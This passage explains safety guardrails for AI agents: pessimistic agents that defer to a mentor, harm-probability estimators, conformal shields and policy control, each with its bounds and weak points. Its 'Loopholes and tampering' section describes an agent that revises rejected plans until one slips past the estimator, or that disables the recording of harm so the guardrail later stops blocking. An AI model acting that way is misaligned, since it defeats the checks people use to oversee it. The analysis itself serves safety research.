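If a guardrail rejects every action, the agent cannot act. In that case, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, an idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). In that paper's design, the agent itself plans pessimistically, and nobody has to define harm.

The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a fraction β of the total. It then finds the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Before acting, it also samples one plausible model of the world and one of the mentor, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn. It hands the decision to the mentor if the mentor's reward exceeds the plan's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that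 worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For such an event E, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time without the mentor is at most

(1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the prior weight of the true world model and c is the relative weight of a pessimistic twin. The twin matches the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As with the ideal imitator's twin hypotheses, data from before E can't rule the twin out. As long as the agent keeps the twin, any plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another action or asks the mentor. The designers need not know what E is, only that it belongs to a class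 of events that programs of limited complexity can recognize.

If w is 1% and c is one in a million, keeping the risk below 5% requires an extremely cautious β of about 0.9999999995. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long time before the agent starts can help by raising the true model's weight. But the agent must weigh every model in a huge class, and Cohen and Hutter offer no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent.

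The theorem also protects only against events that have never happened before. Once an event has happened, even by the mentor's choice, the twin has made a false prediction and the protection ends. A chatbot that has already given out one dangerous recipe would need another safeguard to keep it from giving out a second.

A pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice the reward of the other. The agent eventually chooses the better action noticeably more than half the time, however high β is.

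### Loopholes and tampering

The harm bound holds under any search by the agent only if the guardrail computes the posterior exactly. For realistic problems, designers would have to approximate the posterior with a neural network, which makes mistakes on some actions. Bengio and colleagues ask how designers could ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, and leave the question open. Training the agent without the guardrail's decisions should help, but an agent that revises rejected plans until one passes would still be searching for errors during deployment.

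The agent might also interfere with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. While the recording works, both predict the same data, so no amount of data favors either one. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. It may not block later attempts, because once the recording has failed, the data fit the theory about recorded harm better and the theory about actual harm loses weight, perhaps dramatically.

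*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research program, tries to remove any incentive for the estimator itself to mislead. It describes a predictor that estimates the probability that statements about the world are true. The data set distinguishes facts from claims, so most texts enter as "someone claimed x" and not as x. Training rewards only agreement with the data and the prior, never the effects of a prediction after deployment. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, calls this property consequence invariance.

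A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely harm is if an answer is given and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. With a limit of 1, an answer that raises the risk from one in a million to one in a thousand is withheld, because the log-odds rise by 6.9. An answer that raises the risk from 10% to 20% passes because the log-odds rise by only 0.8, even though it adds far more expected harm. The limit is therefore lax in situations that are already dangerous.

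The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such predictors are rare among all possible ones and that training does not directly favor them. The proof measures harm by the ideal posterior rather than by actual outcomes. The paper also sets requirements for sorting facts from claims but does not give a finished method.

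It also excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or computing power. But an agent looking for loopholes needs to find and act on only one such mistake, so the question from 2024 remains open.

### Shields that measure their own errors

Robotics has a more practical kind of filter called a shield, which predicts where an action would take the robot and blocks the action if the result might be unsafe. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) sets the safety margin with conformal prediction, which uses the sizes of past prediction errors to bound the next one.

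With 99 past errors and a failure rate δ of 2%, the conformal bound Γ is the 98th smallest error. If all 100 errors, including the next, are equally likely to come in any order, the next one is within the bound at least 98% of the time. This holds for any error distribution and any prediction model, although a poor model leads to a wide margin. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that keeps adjusting the bound to recent errors.

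The shield acts only when the robot is near a hazard. It samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each and computes

predicted safety − 2kΓ,

where predicted safety could be the distance to the nearest obstacle and k limits how fast that measure can change with the state. If k is 1, Γ is 0.1 meters and the predicted distance is 0.5 meters, the score is 0.3 and the action passes. At a predicted distance of 0.15 meters, the score is −0.05 and the action fails. The shield picks at random among the best-scoring actions that pass. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest score anyway, since a moving robot can't return "no solution found".

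Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run rate of violations is at most δ + ε(1 − δ), where ε reflects how often no safe action is available. If δ is 2% and ε is 5%, the limit is 6.9%. They tested the shield on two simulated robots in four tasks, varying friction, mass, gravity and other properties between episodes. The shield combined with a safety term in training gave a better balance of reward and violations than six existing methods, including when those properties were outside the training range. The shield acted in 7 to 29% of steps, and the combined method took 5 to 45% more computing time per episode.

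The theorem assumes that the error bound holds 98% of the time. Even if it does, that figure is an average. Suppose the robot spends 90% of its time in open space, where predictions are easy, and 10% near hazards, where the shield matters. If all the large errors occur near hazards, a 2% failure rate overall means a 20% failure rate there. Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence and recommend using the shield as one layer among several.

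### When the agent changes its own data

Conformal prediction depends on past and future errors being interchangeable. An agent that learns breaks this condition because its past data determine its next policy, which determines the situations and actions that come next. Statisticians call this feedback covariate shift. For example, if a shield is calibrated on cautious driving and then permits faster driving, its guarantee doesn't cover the faster driving.

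In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent facing this shift can't predict how the world will respond to a new action, but can compute exactly how likely each of its policies is to choose that action. It can therefore reweight data from a safe policy π₀ to estimate the harm of an optimized policy π. Trying many candidates and keeping the least conservative one that looks safe would reintroduce the optimizer's curse, so the method includes this selection in the calibration.

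The candidates form a single family. Each has probabilities proportional to

min(π, βπ₀),

so β limits how far the new policy can raise any action above its rate under the safe one. Suppose the safe policy takes three actions 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and the optimized policy takes them 30%, 20% and 50% of the time. With a β of 2, the capped values are 30%, 18% and 2%, which rescale to 60%, 36% and 4%. The third action becomes four times as common as under the safe policy instead of 50 times. The agent can sample from this mixture by drawing actions from either policy and rejecting some at random, with no retraining.

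To choose β, the method starts at the most cautious value and raises it step by step. At each step it computes the reweighted average loss and adds the worst possible loss for the next, unseen observation. It stops before this total first exceeds the user's risk limit α. If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α)ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one observation were replaced. With a limit of 10%, losses of 0 or 1 and an ε of 0.05, the guarantee is 14.5%. The proof requires exact weights that take into account every order in which the data could have arrived. Twenty observations already have more than 10¹⁸ possible orders, so the experiments used approximations that the proof doesn't cover.

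In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates protein design, where many sequences are infeasible. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. The method kept this share near the chosen limit while the designs still improved. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Serious harms would need stricter limits, where this benefit may not hold.

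Conformal policy control also limits risk only on average over possible data sets. If half of all calibrations produced a policy with a 1% risk and the other half one with a 19% risk, the average would meet a 10% limit, but half the deployed policies would have nearly twice the allowed risk. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to keep each deployed policy within the limit with a chosen probability. The method estimates the most it might have underestimated any candidate policy's risk and adds that amount to every candidate's estimate. The resulting bound holds for every policy in a finite list at once, so the agent can pick the one with the highest reward among those whose adjusted estimates are within the limit. If there are none, it returns to a known safe policy.

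Guo and colleagues ran the method 500 times on a breast cancer task, with a 4% limit on missed cancers and a permitted failure rate of 10%, and it stayed within that rate. It also stayed within the permitted rate in an investment task and, with the rate set at 20%, in question answering. The question-answering test used a fixed series of models, so the agent could not influence its data. The guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity, and it assumes that every policy gives every action at least some minimum probability. A chatbot has so many possible long answers that this minimum would be practically zero.

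Both methods correct for changes in what the agent does, but assume that the situations it faces keep coming from the same distribution. A chatbot can change that distribution. If it becomes more willing to discuss a dangerous subject, more people may ask about it, and reweighting old conversations by the chatbot's own probabilities would not reveal the added risk.
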